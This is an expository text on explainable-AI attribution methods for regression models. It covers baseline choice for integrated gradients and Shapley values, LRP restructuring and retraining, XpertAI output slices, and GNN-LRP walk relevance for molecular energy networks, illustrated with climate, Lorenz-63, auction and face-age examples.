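Sarpong and Commey describe a related method, expected gradients, which draws its baselines at random from the training data. The model's outputs for these baselines generally differ, so the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction. This is convenient if the user wants the average as the reference value. For any other value, the user would have to draw baselines only from training inputs with predictions close to it, and there may be few of them.

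Clipping $g$ at zero to get $g^+$, as in the auction, avoids the search for new root points. It requires

$$0 \le \tilde{y} \le f(x)$$

The left-hand inequality keeps the old root point usable, because $g = -\tilde{y} \le 0$ there and so $g^+ = 0$. The right-hand inequality ensures that clipping doesn't change the quantity to be explained, $f(x) - \tilde{y}$. If $f(x) \le \tilde{y} \le 0$, one can use $\min(0, g(x))$ instead of $g^+$.

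Clipping takes almost no computation. Letzgus and colleagues consider its bias less serious than the bias from choosing a new root point, but the last two rows of the table show that the result still depends on the old root point.

The condition also excludes many ordinary questions, such as why a flat costs 100 euros less than a typical one. Here the reference value is above the prediction, so the clipped function is zero at the explained input and there is no relevance to distribute among the input features.

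### Built-in baselines

Some methods have a hidden baseline. The simplest is gradient × input, which multiplies each feature by the model's slope at the explained input. The result approximates a comparison with an input of all zeros. A feature with a value of zero, such as a place at 0 °C in a map of Celsius temperatures, therefore always gets a score of zero, even if that value matters.

Preparing the data differently can change this baseline. Higgs and colleagues point out that if we first subtract each feature's average, as is common, an input of zero means an average input. The same code then explains a departure from the average instead of from zero.

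LRP has no single baseline input, but Higgs and colleagues describe its rules as comparing each neuron with a state in which its output is zero. The basic rule reaches this state by shrinking all the neuron's inputs towards zero. The positive-only rule shrinks only the inputs with positive contributions, so negative contributions stay the same and get no score.

### One climate prediction, four baselines

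Most geoscience models predict quantities such as temperature or rainfall. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) argued that researchers in the field had overlooked the effect of the baseline. Their example was the network that predicts the Earth's average temperature from a map.

They trained the network on 70 climate simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 and tested it on 10 more. The simulations share greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and other outside influences but differ in their chance fluctuations. The network received one simulation's map of 10,512 temperatures for one year and had to predict the average over all the simulations. To do this well, it had to detect the lasting effect of the outside influences and ignore chance events such as an El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific. Its average error was about 0.07 °C.

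For one simulation's map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with four baseline inputs:

| Baseline input | Network's output | Difference to explain | Regions with the strongest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Most of the area between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
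| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas were among the most important regions when the baseline was 1850–1880 but not when it was zero, while much of the deep tropics mattered only with the zero baseline. With the same baseline, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) gave almost identical maps, so the baseline mattered far more than the method. However, Mamalakis and colleagues note that the methods probably agreed because the network was small and its task nearly linear.

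In a nearly linear model, each score is roughly a weight times the distance from the baseline, so warm regions tend to get high scores from a zero baseline whatever the network has learned about heat. This is a simpler explanation of the zero-baseline map than the one they gave, which was that the network had learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the Earth from being at 0 °C. The baseline, an all-zero map, was also unlike anything in the training data.

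The comparison with 2025 was more informative. In this simulation, 2025 had a strong El Niño and 2022 did not, but the tropical Pacific received no strong scores. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore El Niño, as it should. The two years have similar maps apart from such fluctuations, so the test is easy to interpret. Clipping could not have provided this comparison, because the reference value of 15.7 °C is above the prediction.

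### The Lorenz-63 study

Mamalakis and colleagues had no independent way to calculate what the scores should be. Higgs and colleagues did have one in their August 2026 study of the Lorenz-63 system, whose three equations are a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The state $(x, y, z)$ follows a butterfly-shaped path. It circles in one wing, or lobe, for a while and then crosses to the other. Inside a lobe, two nearby states stay close together for some time. Between the lobes, a tiny change in $x$ or $y$ can determine which lobe the state enters next.

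Higgs and colleagues simulated 200,000 small time steps and trained a network on part of the data to predict the state 25 steps ahead. Its predictions accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variance in new data. The researchers then explained the predictions with seven methods: sensitivity analysis, gradient × input, LRP with three rules, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values.

A physical reference for each family of methods was calculated by putting the slopes of the true forecast, instead of the network's slopes, into the formulas for sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and integrated gradients. With signs taken into account, sensitivity analysis had almost no correlation with the methods that have a built-in baseline (−0.08 to 0.02).

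Higgs and colleagues used the climatological mean, the system's long-term average state, as the main baseline for integrated gradients and Shapley values. They then repeated the integrated-gradients calculation with an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe as the baseline. They measured each variable's importance by adding up the absolute values of its scores for all three outputs.

With the extreme state as the baseline, importance was close to zero for nearby states in the left lobe and grew towards the right lobe. With the climatological mean, which lies between the lobes, importance was roughly similar in both lobes. The network, the method and the explained states were the same in both cases. A variable can therefore look important in one lobe just because its value there is far from the baseline.

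The climatological mean also has a drawback. All three variables had little importance near the centre of the butterfly, where the states are close to the mean, even though small changes there have the largest consequences. When Higgs and colleagues calculated Shapley values with replacement values from real states near the explained one, $x$ and $y$ became important between the lobes, much as in a sensitivity analysis. A forecaster who wants to know what makes today unusual could use the mean, but one who is worried about a sudden change would do better with nearby states.

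The physical references can't determine which baseline is right, because the reference for integrated gradients also needs a baseline input. It can only show whether the network's slopes match the true ones after someone has chosen that baseline. Surprisingly, the scores agreed least with the physical references inside the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still predict well. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the explanation describes the physics, at least in this small system. Nobody has yet tested whether the same is true of operational weather models.

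### Rules, disclosure and the user's question

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose strict rules for classifiers with two classes. The best baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, and should resemble the data on which the network was trained. It should also be the point on the boundary closest to the explained input, so that the path between them doesn't cross the boundary again.

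Their algorithm finds points on the boundary by starting from an example and repeatedly stepping towards a random example of the class that is currently less likely. The steps get smaller as the probability approaches 0.5. They tested it on four artificial datasets, including simulated brain images.

In regression, the user has to choose a reference value first. The set of inputs with that output could then replace the boundary. The rule about realistic data makes good sense here, because 3 kilograms at 67 cents is a poor comparison if no shop has ever charged so little. The rule about closeness is less useful when the features have different units, as in the purchase example. Morasso and colleagues also consider it an advantage that their best baselines give only positive scores. This isn't always possible in regression, because in the comparison of 2022 with 2025 the scores have to add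 up to a negative number.

The 2026 checklist by Sarpong and Commey has ten items, including the output being explained, the baseline, the meaning of an absent feature and the path or sampling scheme. It doesn't prescribe a baseline, so a study could use a baseline of zero for the climate network and satisfy every item. But readers would at least know that the scores explain a difference of 15.4 °C and could decide whether they care about it. This would be an improvement on 2022, when, according to Mamalakis and colleagues, geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline.

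Letzgus and colleagues, Mamalakis and colleagues, and Higgs and colleagues all hold that the choice of comparison depends on what the user wants to know. This is persuasive, but it settles the choice only if the question specifies a complete input. "Why was 2022 warmer than 1850–1880?" does so because there is an average map for those years. "Why does this cost 6 euros and not 2?" specifies only an output, so the user has to make the question more specific or accept a range of answers. General rules are most useful in this second case, since a preference for realistic inputs can rule out some of the candidates.

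### Why molecules are a hard case

For atomization energies, the reference value is easy to choose, since zero corresponds to the separated atoms. The baseline input is harder to choose because no molecule is an obvious default. Setting all of a molecule's coordinates to zero would put every atom in the same place. Molecules also can't be averaged as temperature maps can, because they differ in the number and kinds of their atoms.

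The separated atoms are a possible baseline input, but the straight path from them to the molecule passes through arrangements in which every bond is stretched. QM9 contains only relaxed molecules, so training a network on it does not constrain the network's slopes along most of this path. The Shapley value has a similar problem, because leaving out some of the atoms of benzene produces fragments that are nothing like the molecules in the dataset.

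The path between two realistic shapes of the same molecule can be unrealistic, even though each atom has a counterpart. When a methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms attached) rotates by 180 degrees around the bond that connects it to the rest of the molecule, the hydrogen atoms move along arcs. Integrated gradients instead uses a straight line, on which each hydrogen atom crosses the axis of rotation, and halfway along the path all three are at the same point. Higgs and colleagues similarly warn that a path between two physically possible weather states may cross states without physical meaning.

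Checking conservation wouldn't reveal the problem. Sarpong and Commey show that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs on any smooth path, but how they divide it depends on the path. For the purchase, raising the quantity from 0 to 3 before raising the price from 0 to 2 attributes all 6 euros to the price, and the opposite order attributes them all to the quantity. Similarly, the scores of the methyl group's atoms would add up to the correct difference in predicted energy even if they came mostly from impossible shapes. A path that follows the rotation would avoid these shapes, but someone has to know that path in advance.

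## How can relevance propagation explain the difference from a chosen value?

With integrated gradients or the Shapley value, a user can ask a different question by choosing another baseline input. LRP has no baseline input. It divides up the network's output, so the network has to output the difference $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$. Subtracting $\tilde{y}$ from the last layer's bias does this in one step but barely changes the explanation.

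### Why changing the last bias is not enough

Letzgus and colleagues write the price in the two-bidder auction as a small neural network with three hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(x_2 - x_1)$$

Here $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks. The first neuron contributes the average of the two bids, and the other two contribute half the amount by which one bid exceeds the other. For bids of 1,100 and 900, the activations are 2,000, 200 and 0, so the neurons contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the price.

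Now give the last layer a bias of −1,000, so that the network outputs the 100 above the base price. The neurons' contributions are still 1,000, 100 and 0. If the denominator of the LRP rule includes the bias, the neurons receive exactly those amounts, as before, and the bias absorbs −1,000. If the denominator leaves the bias out, they receive about 91, 9 and 0, which are the old scores divided by 11. Further down, the activations haven't changed either, so LRP splits each neuron's relevance in the same proportions as before. The bidders therefore get their old scores or a constant multiple of them. (A stabilising constant in the denominator can cause small deviations.)

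In both cases, the first neuron receives ten times as much relevance as the second, although the average bid equals the base price and only the difference between the bids raises the price above it. A useful explanation has to shift relevance from the first neuron to the second, which requires changing the hidden layers. Letzgus and colleagues change them by either retraining the network or rewriting its last layers.

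### Retraining

In the first approach, a new network $\hat{g}$ with parameters $\theta$ learns to output the difference directly:

1. Choose the reference value $\tilde{y}$ and a band of differences, from $\tau^-$ to $\tau^+$, that matter for the question.
2. For each training example $x_n$, subtract $\tilde{y}$ from the original network's output to get the new target $g(x_n)$.
3. Start from the original network's weights and freeze the bias of the last layer at its old value.
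4. Adjust the other parameters to minimise the squared error inside the band:

$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \sum_{n} \bigl(\hat{g}(x_n; \theta) - g(x_n)\bigr)^2 \cdot 1_{\{\tau^- \le g(x_n) \le \tau^+\}}$$

5. Stop when the new network is about as accurate as the original, and apply LRP to it.

The last factor in the sum is 1 for examples inside the band and 0 for all others. A seller with a base price of 1,000 might set the band from 700 to 1,500, so that the network doesn't use its capacity on very cheap or very expensive items. Letzgus and colleagues advise against a band so narrow that the network becomes less accurate on new data.

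Without step 3, training could subtract $\tilde{y}$ from the last bias, which would reduce the error to zero but leave the explanation almost the same. With this bias frozen, the change has to happen lower in the network, where it alters the activations that LRP uses. To keep the new network close to the old one, a user can also freeze the lower layers, or freeze all the weights and train only the biases below the last layer.

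The main risk is that the new network computes the same answers in a different way. Suppose that, in the data used for retraining, the highest bidder always registered first. The new network could learn to rely on registration order, and LRP would then give this feature a high score even if the original network did not use it. Conversely, if the original network relied on registration order and the new one does not, the explanation hides a real weakness. Comparing the accuracy of the two networks on similar data would not reveal either problem.

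Retraining also requires the training data, or data with a similar distribution, and a new network for each reference value. But it works for almost any architecture. Letzgus and colleagues used it for SchNet, which predicts atomization energies.

### Restructuring

The second approach rewrites the last layers by hand and involves no training. It applies to networks that end in a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear layer. Write the output as $y = \sum_j a_j w_j + b$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its weight. The aim is to subtract the reference value from the activations instead of the bias:

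$$y - \tilde{y} = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)\, w_j + b \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j w_j = \tilde{y}$$

Many reference activations $\tilde{a}_j$ satisfy this condition. If we made them proportional to the original activations, we would only get the old scores multiplied by a constant. Letzgus and colleagues instead use a strategy that they call flooding. They subtract the same level $t$ from every activation, set negative results to zero, and choose $t$ so that the condition holds:

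$$\tilde{a}_j = \rho(a_j - t)$$

When $t$ is positive, the remainder $a_j - \tilde{a}_j$ is the smaller of $a_j$ and $t$. In other words, flooding caps all activations at the same level. In the auction, the reference activations have to sum to 2,000 because each weight is 1/2. A level of 100 gives 1,900, 100 and 0, which leaves

$$(2000,\ 200,\ 0) - (1900,\ 100,\ 0) = (100,\ 100,\ 0)$$

The neurons for the average and the difference now contribute 50 each, so the share of the average falls from 10/11 to one half.

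LRP can't directly handle a ReLU neuron with a constant subtracted from its output. Letzgus and colleagues therefore replace each neuron with three ordinary ones, using the identity

$$\rho(z) - \tilde{a} = \rho(z - \tilde{a}) + \rho(-z) - \rho(-z + \tilde{a})$$

where $z$ is the neuron's input before the ReLU. With $\tilde{a} = 3$, the two sides agree for a large, a small and a negative $z$:

| $z$ | $\rho(z) - 3$ | $\rho(z - 3)$ | $\rho(-z)$ | $-\rho(-z + 3)$ | Sum of the last three |
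|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −4 | −3 |

To build the three copies, one multiplies the incoming weights and the old bias by 1, −1 and −1 respectively, adds $-\tilde{a}$, 0 and $\tilde{a}$ to the biases, and multiplies the outgoing weights by 1, 1 and −1. A January 2023 revision of Letzgus and colleagues' paper corrects a sign error in this part, so readers of the earlier version may want to check the formula.

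The new network computes exactly $f(x) - \tilde{y}$, so restructuring doesn't change what the predictions are based on, as retraining can. Restructuring is about as fast as ordinary LRP, although the reference activations depend on the input and have to be computed for each explanation. A network with several outputs has to be restructured separately for each output.

### What happens to the bidders' scores

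The improvement in the hidden layer carries over to the bidders' scores only with a suitable LRP rule. The table compares restructuring with multiplying the old scores by 100/1,100. The clipped Shapley values calculated earlier (100 for A and 0 for B) are the standard for both. The denominators omit the biases.

| Rule for the lower layer | Old scores, multiplied (A, B) | After restructuring (A, B) |
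|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 100, 0 | 302.5, −202.5 |
| LRP-γ with γ = 2.5 | 62, 38 | 93, 7 |
| Positive contributions only | 59, 41 | 77.5, 22.5 |

Restructuring brings the scores much closer to 100 and 0 with LRP-γ, the setting that Letzgus and colleagues used in their tests, but makes them much worse with the basic rule. The neuron for the difference has inputs of 1,100 and −900, which nearly cancel, so the basic rule gives A 5.5 times the neuron's relevance and B −4.5 times. Restructuring makes this distortion more visible because it gives the neuron a larger share of the relevance.

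If the basic rule included the biases in its denominators, the restructuring would have no effect on the inputs' scores. In a ReLU network, that version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input, and subtracting a constant from a function doesn't change its gradient. The bidders would get 1,100 and 0, and the biases would absorb the remaining −1,000.

Flooding also assumes that large activations represent coarse effects, such as the general price level, and small ones represent fine effects. This holds in the auction network, but another network could compute the same price differently. Suppose 20 neurons, each with an activation of 100 and a weight of 1/2, replace the neuron for the average. The network still computes the same price for any two bids, but the level that leaves a total of 100 is now about 9.5. The average keeps 95 per cent of the relevance, more than the 91 per cent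 it had before flooding.

Letzgus and colleagues saw signs of this problem. Restructuring had a larger advantage over multiplication in networks with 20 hidden neurons. They attribute this to small networks having less room to spread one large effect over many neurons. They suggest adding neurons gradually during training to separate coarse and fine effects.

### Tests on five datasets

Letzgus and colleagues tested both methods on five datasets with 4 to 13 features, few enough to calculate Shapley values exactly. Three were artificial: the maximum of eight numbers, a linear function in which four of eight features matter, and the nonlinear Friedman benchmark. The other two contain the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and 506 house values from Boston. For each dataset, they trained networks with 256 hidden neurons, repeated every experiment ten times, and tried a low, a middle and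 a high reference value.

Averaged over the three reference values, the squared errors relative to the clipped Shapley values were as follows, on the scale where random scores with the correct sum have an error of 1:

| Dataset | Multiplying the old scores | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Linear | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Friedman | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
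| Diabetes | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The average reductions, 22 per cent for restructuring and 17 per cent for retraining, are modest. Because the errors are squared, a 22 per cent reduction brings a typical score only about 12 per cent closer to the standard.

The results were weakest on Boston. Retraining improved on multiplication by only about 3 per cent, and its error with the high reference value was 0.82, not much better than random scores. Restructuring had an error of 0.61 in the same case, but the results varied considerably between repetitions. Boston has the most features of the five datasets, although this alone doesn't explain why it was so difficult.

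The choice of standard also affects the results. Suppose two features add 600 and 400 euros to a price of 1,000, and the reference value is 750. Neither feature reaches 750 alone, so the clipped Shapley values divide the extra 250 euros equally, giving 125 each. Multiplying each contribution by 0.25 gives 150 and 100 instead. The test would count this second answer as an error, though it is hard to see why an equal split should be correct for a simple sum. This may explain part of the large errors on the linear dataset. The agreement with Shapley values shows only that the method of Letzgus and colleagues comes closer to one particular way of dividing the difference, although they take it as a demonstration that the method is faithful.

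### Ages of faces

Letzgus and colleagues also used restructuring on a network that predicts age from photographs. Their dataset had about 20,000 aligned face images, with young people over-represented. The lower layers of the network came from VGG-16, an image network pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, and the top consisted of 256 ReLU neurons and a linear output. They did not retrain the network for each reference value, because that would have taken too long.

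Nine heat maps explain the predicted age for each of three people, aged 1, 50 and 96, relative to reference values of 10, 40 and 80 years. Red marks features that raise the predicted age above the reference value, and blue marks features that lower it.

| Person | Relative to 10 years | Relative to a higher age |
|---|---|---|
| 96 years old | Red over all the facial features | At 80 years, red mainly around the eyes |
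| 50 years old | Mostly red | At 40 years, no strong scores on the face |
| 1 year old | Blue mainly around the eyes | At 40 and 80 years, blue over much of the face, but the hat counts increasingly towards a higher age |

The maps for the 96-year-old show why a nearby reference value is useful. An old face differs from a ten-year-old's in almost every way, so the first map contains little information. The map relative to 80 years highlights one region.

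For comparison, Letzgus and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a person was over 50. It gave only one map per photograph, so it couldn't provide separate explanations relative to 10, 40 and 80 years.

The three photographs show that the maps change with the reference value in ways that make sense to a viewer, but not how often this happens or whether the maps are faithful. Letzgus and colleagues suggest that the network may have mistaken the baby's hat for white hair, but they did not test this by removing the hat and predicting the age again. They also point out that LRP could assign a number of years to each facial feature, which would be more useful than a colour, but the figure shows only colours.

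In the maps for the baby, the reference values are above the predicted age, and Letzgus and colleagues changed the flooding rule for such cases. To imitate the activations of an older face, they lower reference activations with negative weights by $t$ and raise those with positive weights by $t/4$. They don't derive the factor of one quarter. The tests on the five datasets didn't cover this version of the rule, because they included only reference values below the prediction, where clipping works.

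### XpertAI and ranges of the output

Retraining and restructuring deal with one reference value at a time. XpertAI, the method of Letzgus, Müller and Montavon that divides the output into slices $z_m$ of width $\tau$, explains each slice once. A user can then combine the slices into a query

$$q = \sum_m w_m z_m$$

with a weight $w_m$ for each slice. If the attribution method is linear in the output, the explanation of the query is the same weighted sum of the slice explanations. If the scores for each slice add up to that slice, the scores for the query add up to $q$.

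In the auction with slices of 500, weights of 0, 0 and 1 select only the highest slice and give the explanation relative to 1,000, which is 100 for A and 0 for B. Weights of 0, 1 and 1 add the middle slice's 300 for A and 200 for B. Without a new calculation, this gives the explanation relative to 500, which is 400 for A and 200 for B.

If the reference value falls inside a slice, the result is only approximate. For a reference value of 800, we could give the middle slice a weight of 0.4, because 200 of its 500 units lie above 800. This gives 220 and 80, while clipping at 800 gives 250 and 50. Narrower slices reduce the error but require more explanations.

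With integrated gradients or the Shapley value, we only need to clip the output to create the slices, but LRP again needs a change to the network. If we computed each slice from the final output $y$, LRP would pass the relevance of every slice back through $y$ and divide it in the same proportions, so the explanations of the slices would differ only in size, just as when we change the last bias.

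Letzgus, Müller and Montavon therefore train a replacement for the top of the network. It takes the hidden activations and computes a separate number $s_m$ for each slice, which it then clips to between 0 and $\tau$. Training minimises the following loss:

$$\ell(s_m, z_m) = \begin{cases} \max(0, s_m) & \text{if } z_m = 0 \\ |s_m - z_m| & \text{if } 0 < z_m < \tau \\ \max(0, \tau - s_m) & \text{if } z_m = \tau \end{cases}$$

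For the slice from 500 to 1,000, a price of 700 requires $s_m$ to be 200. A price of 300 allows any value up to 0, and a price of 1,100 allows any value of at least 500. Each part of the new network therefore only has to be precise within its own range and can specialise in the features that matter there.

As with retraining, the replacement may rely on different features from the original part. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon randomly switch off hidden activations during training, so that the replacement has to match the original network's output on incomplete information as well as its normal predictions. They also recommend using the simplest replacement that fits the slices and freezing the bias in the output layer. A linear layer without a bias was enough for some of their small datasets, while fine-tuning a copy of the original top layers worked well for others.

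One of their tests placed images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each digit filled one third of the scale, and an image's position within that third depended on how far the digit was rotated. In the ranges for 5 and 6, the slice explanations showed that the network used this rotation, which wasn't visible in the average standard explanation.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced pixels in order of their scores and recorded how the prediction changed. A good ranking gives a large area between the resulting curve and a straight line. The replacement pixels came from real images with outputs near the reference value. For different numbers of slices, the areas were:

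| Slices | Standard LRP | LRP with slices | Standard integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

The slices helped LRP much more than integrated gradients. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon explain that their standard integrated gradients already used the average image as a baseline, while standard LRP had no comparable way to take the context into account. On this dataset, however, standard integrated gradients still gave a better ranking than LRP with slices in every row.

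LRP's gains also depended strongly on the data. With three slices, its score improved by 19.8 per cent on the wine ratings and 12.6 per cent on the Friedman data, but by only 3.8 per cent on the diabetes data and 2.5 per cent on California house prices. The number of slices did not need to match the number of digits, and five slices worked well even though their edges cut across the digits. For other data, the researchers suggest looking for ranges in which the hidden activations behave differently.

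Replacing pixels in order tests only the ranking of the scores. The wind turbine test, in which five slices brought LRP much closer to the known losses, also tested the size of the scores. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon created these losses by multiplying the power at low and medium wind speeds by the cube of the cosine of the angle between the rotor and the wind. The angle was at most 15 degrees, so the largest loss was about 10 per cent. The turbine test is stronger evidence than the pixel test, although it concerns one feature of one turbine.

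Like clipping, XpertAI can't explain why a prediction is below a reference value, unless the user reverses the scale and trains a new set of slices. For such predictions, the user can at least try restructuring with its modified flooding rule.

Letzgus (2024), in *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, describes XpertAI as an extension of retraining and restructuring, but the experiments in the XpertAI paper compare it only with standard LRP and standard integrated gradients. It is therefore unclear whether someone with a single reference value should train XpertAI's slices or use restructuring, which needs no training and leaves the function unchanged.

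### Use by other researchers

XpertAI won the best paper award at the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, according to *XAI 2025* (2025), a notice from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where XpertAI's creators work. The code for restructuring is public. Its entry in the Ecosyste.ms software index, *Toward Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Regression Models*, lists one function for flooding and another for rewriting the top layers, for use with existing LRP software. The entry lists only four copies of the code by other users, so few people seem to have built on it.

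Recent applications cite the work on reference values but still use LRP in its standard form, as Higgs and colleagues did for the Lorenz-63 system. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025) presents the standard LRP rules for a network that predicts how much longer a machine will work. If the network predicts 80 hours, these rules divide the 80 hours among the inputs. An engineer who expected 200 hours would probably rather know why the prediction is 120 hours lower.

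## How is a predicted molecular energy divided among atoms and bonds?

SchNet's last step adds up one number per atom to get the predicted energy, so the network already divides that energy exactly among the atoms, with no extra computation. However, each atom's number also reflects its neighbours, and Esders and colleagues consider such a division useful but very limited because it doesn't show whether an energy comes from single atoms or from interactions among many of them. Some networks divide the energy differently. Allegro, for example, adds up one number per pair of neighbouring atoms.

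A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a two-layer network represents an oxygen atom and a hydrogen atom by one number each. Each layer adds half of the other atom's number to each atom's own. The final numbers are the energy terms, in eV.

| | Oxygen | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 4.5 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 5.25 |

The network predicts an energy of 11.25 eV and itself assigns 5.25 eV of it to hydrogen. But without the oxygen atom, hydrogen's contribution would have stayed at 1 eV.

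Esders and colleagues caution against measuring the interaction between atoms A and B by moving A slightly and recording how B's energy term changes. Moving A also changes its distances to all the other atoms, which then send different messages to B, so the change isn't due to the interaction between A and B alone. The molecule's new shape may also be unlike anything in the training data.

### Keeping the route

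Ordinary LRP passes the predicted energy back to the numbers each atom started with. In the example, it gives oxygen 9 eV and hydrogen 2.25 eV. These scores show which atom the information came from, but not the path it took to the output. Oxygen's 9 eV includes contributions from information that stayed on the oxygen atom and from information that reached the output through hydrogen.

An atom in a middle layer may have sent information to several atoms in the layer above. On the way back, LRP adds up the relevance from all of them before passing it further down, so we can no longer tell which route each amount took.

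Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, introduced GNN-LRP, which leaves out this sum and keeps a separate score for each receiving atom:

$$R_{jkl\ldots} = \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_{kl\ldots}$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the contribution of atom $j$ to atom $k$ in the next layer, and the dots stand for the atoms in the layers above. The calculation has three steps:

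1. Choose an atom in the last layer and take its energy term as the relevance.
2. Divide this relevance among the atoms in the layer below, in proportion to their contributions, and label each part with both atoms.
3. Repeat the division in every layer, adding one atom to the label each time.

Of hydrogen's 5.25 eV, 3 eV came from hydrogen itself and 2.25 eV from oxygen in the second layer. The 3 eV divides into 2 eV from oxygen and 1 eV from hydrogen, because these were the contributions to hydrogen's number in the first layer. The 2.25 eV divides into 2 eV from oxygen and 0.25 eV from hydrogen. Only 1 eV therefore stayed on the hydrogen atom throughout.

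The label at the end is a walk, with one atom for the starting numbers and one for each layer. A network with $T$ layers thus has walks of $T + 1$ atoms, and the same atom can appear more than once. The example has eight walks, written here from the start to the output:

| Atoms visited | Walks and their scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen only | OOO 4 | 4 |
| Hydrogen only | HHH 1 | 1 |
| Both | OOH 2, OHH 2, OHO 1, HOH 0.25, HHO 0.5, HOO 0.5 | 6.25 |

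In a real network, each atom has a list of numbers instead of one. GNN-LRP still adds up the relevance from the different neurons of the receiving atom $k$, but it never mixes different receiving atoms. With $b$ and $c$ for neurons of atoms $j$ and $k$, the rule becomes

$$R^{b}_{jkl\ldots} = \sum_c \frac{z^{bc}_{jk}}{\sum_{b',\,j'} z^{b'c}_{j'k}}\, R^{c}_{kl\ldots}$$

and the score of a walk is the sum over the neurons of its first atom.

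Each step only divides relevance that was already there, so the scores of all walks $\mathcal{W}$ add up to the prediction:

$$\sum_{\mathcal{W}} R_{\mathcal{W}} = y$$

Esders and colleagues state as a general property of the method that the relevance scores add up to the prediction. Schnake and colleagues are more careful, because biases can absorb or add relevance, as in ordinary LRP. In their test networks for artificial graphs, they allowed only biases of zero or less so that LRP would conserve the prediction better. Anyone who wants to read an energy model's scores in eV should first check whether they add up to the prediction.

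### The Taylor expansion behind the walks

A Taylor expansion writes a function near a reference point as a sum of terms. The first-order terms give the separate effects of the variables, and the higher-order terms give the combined effects of several variables. Schnake and colleagues apply this expansion to the strengths of the connections between atoms, including each atom's connection to itself.

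These strengths enter the calculation again in every layer, so they multiply each other. In the example, the walk OOH contributes

$$4 \times \lambda_{OO} \times \lambda_{OH} = 4 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 2$$

where $\lambda_{OH}$ is the strength of the connection from oxygen to hydrogen. The whole output is a sum of eight such products. A first-order analysis can't separate them, but a second-order one can, and a network with $T$ layers needs terms of order $T$.

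Schnake and colleagues prove that no other terms are needed under two conditions. The network must consist of linear pieces, and multiplying the input of any layer by a positive number must multiply its output by the same number. If the reference point is a copy of the molecule with all connections shrunk towards zero, the terms of every order except $T$ vanish. Each remaining term belongs to a collection $\mathcal{B}$ of $T$ connections. If connection $e$ occurs $n_e$ times in the collection, the term is

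$$R_{\mathcal{B}} = \Bigl(\prod_{e} \frac{\lambda_e^{n_e}}{n_e!}\Bigr) \Bigl(\prod_{e} \frac{\partial^{n_e}}{\partial \lambda_e^{n_e}}\Bigr) f$$

The factorials $n_e!$ correct for connections that occur more than once. The formula ignores the order of the connections, but walks preserve it. For example, with three layers, the walks OOHO and OHOO use the same connections, but oxygen's information reaches hydrogen one layer earlier in OHOO.

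Calculating high-order derivatives of a large network directly is impractical. Schnake and colleagues show that a chain of first-order steps, one per layer, gives the same terms, with each step multiplying a slope by a connection strength. GNN-LRP replaces these steps with LRP steps. If the LRP rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, the scores no longer equal the Taylor terms, and the justification becomes approximate.

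The reference point removes each atom's connection to itself, so it does not represent separated atoms, which would keep these connections. Walks that stay on one atom can have large scores, such as 4 eV for OOO, even though separated atoms have an atomization energy of zero.

### From walks to atoms, bonds and groups

A single walk is too abstract to compare with chemistry, so Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Peering inside the black box*, pool all walks that visit the same set of atoms in any order. This gives a score for each atom, each pair and each larger group of up to $T + 1$ atoms.

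In a water molecule, even the two hydrogen atoms are only about 1.5 Å apart (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), so a typical network links every atom to every other. If each atom also has a link to itself, two layers give $3^3 = 27$ walks:

| Atoms visited | Example | Number of walks |
|---|---|---|
| One | O, O, O | 3 |
| Exactly two | O, H, H (the same hydrogen twice) | 18 |
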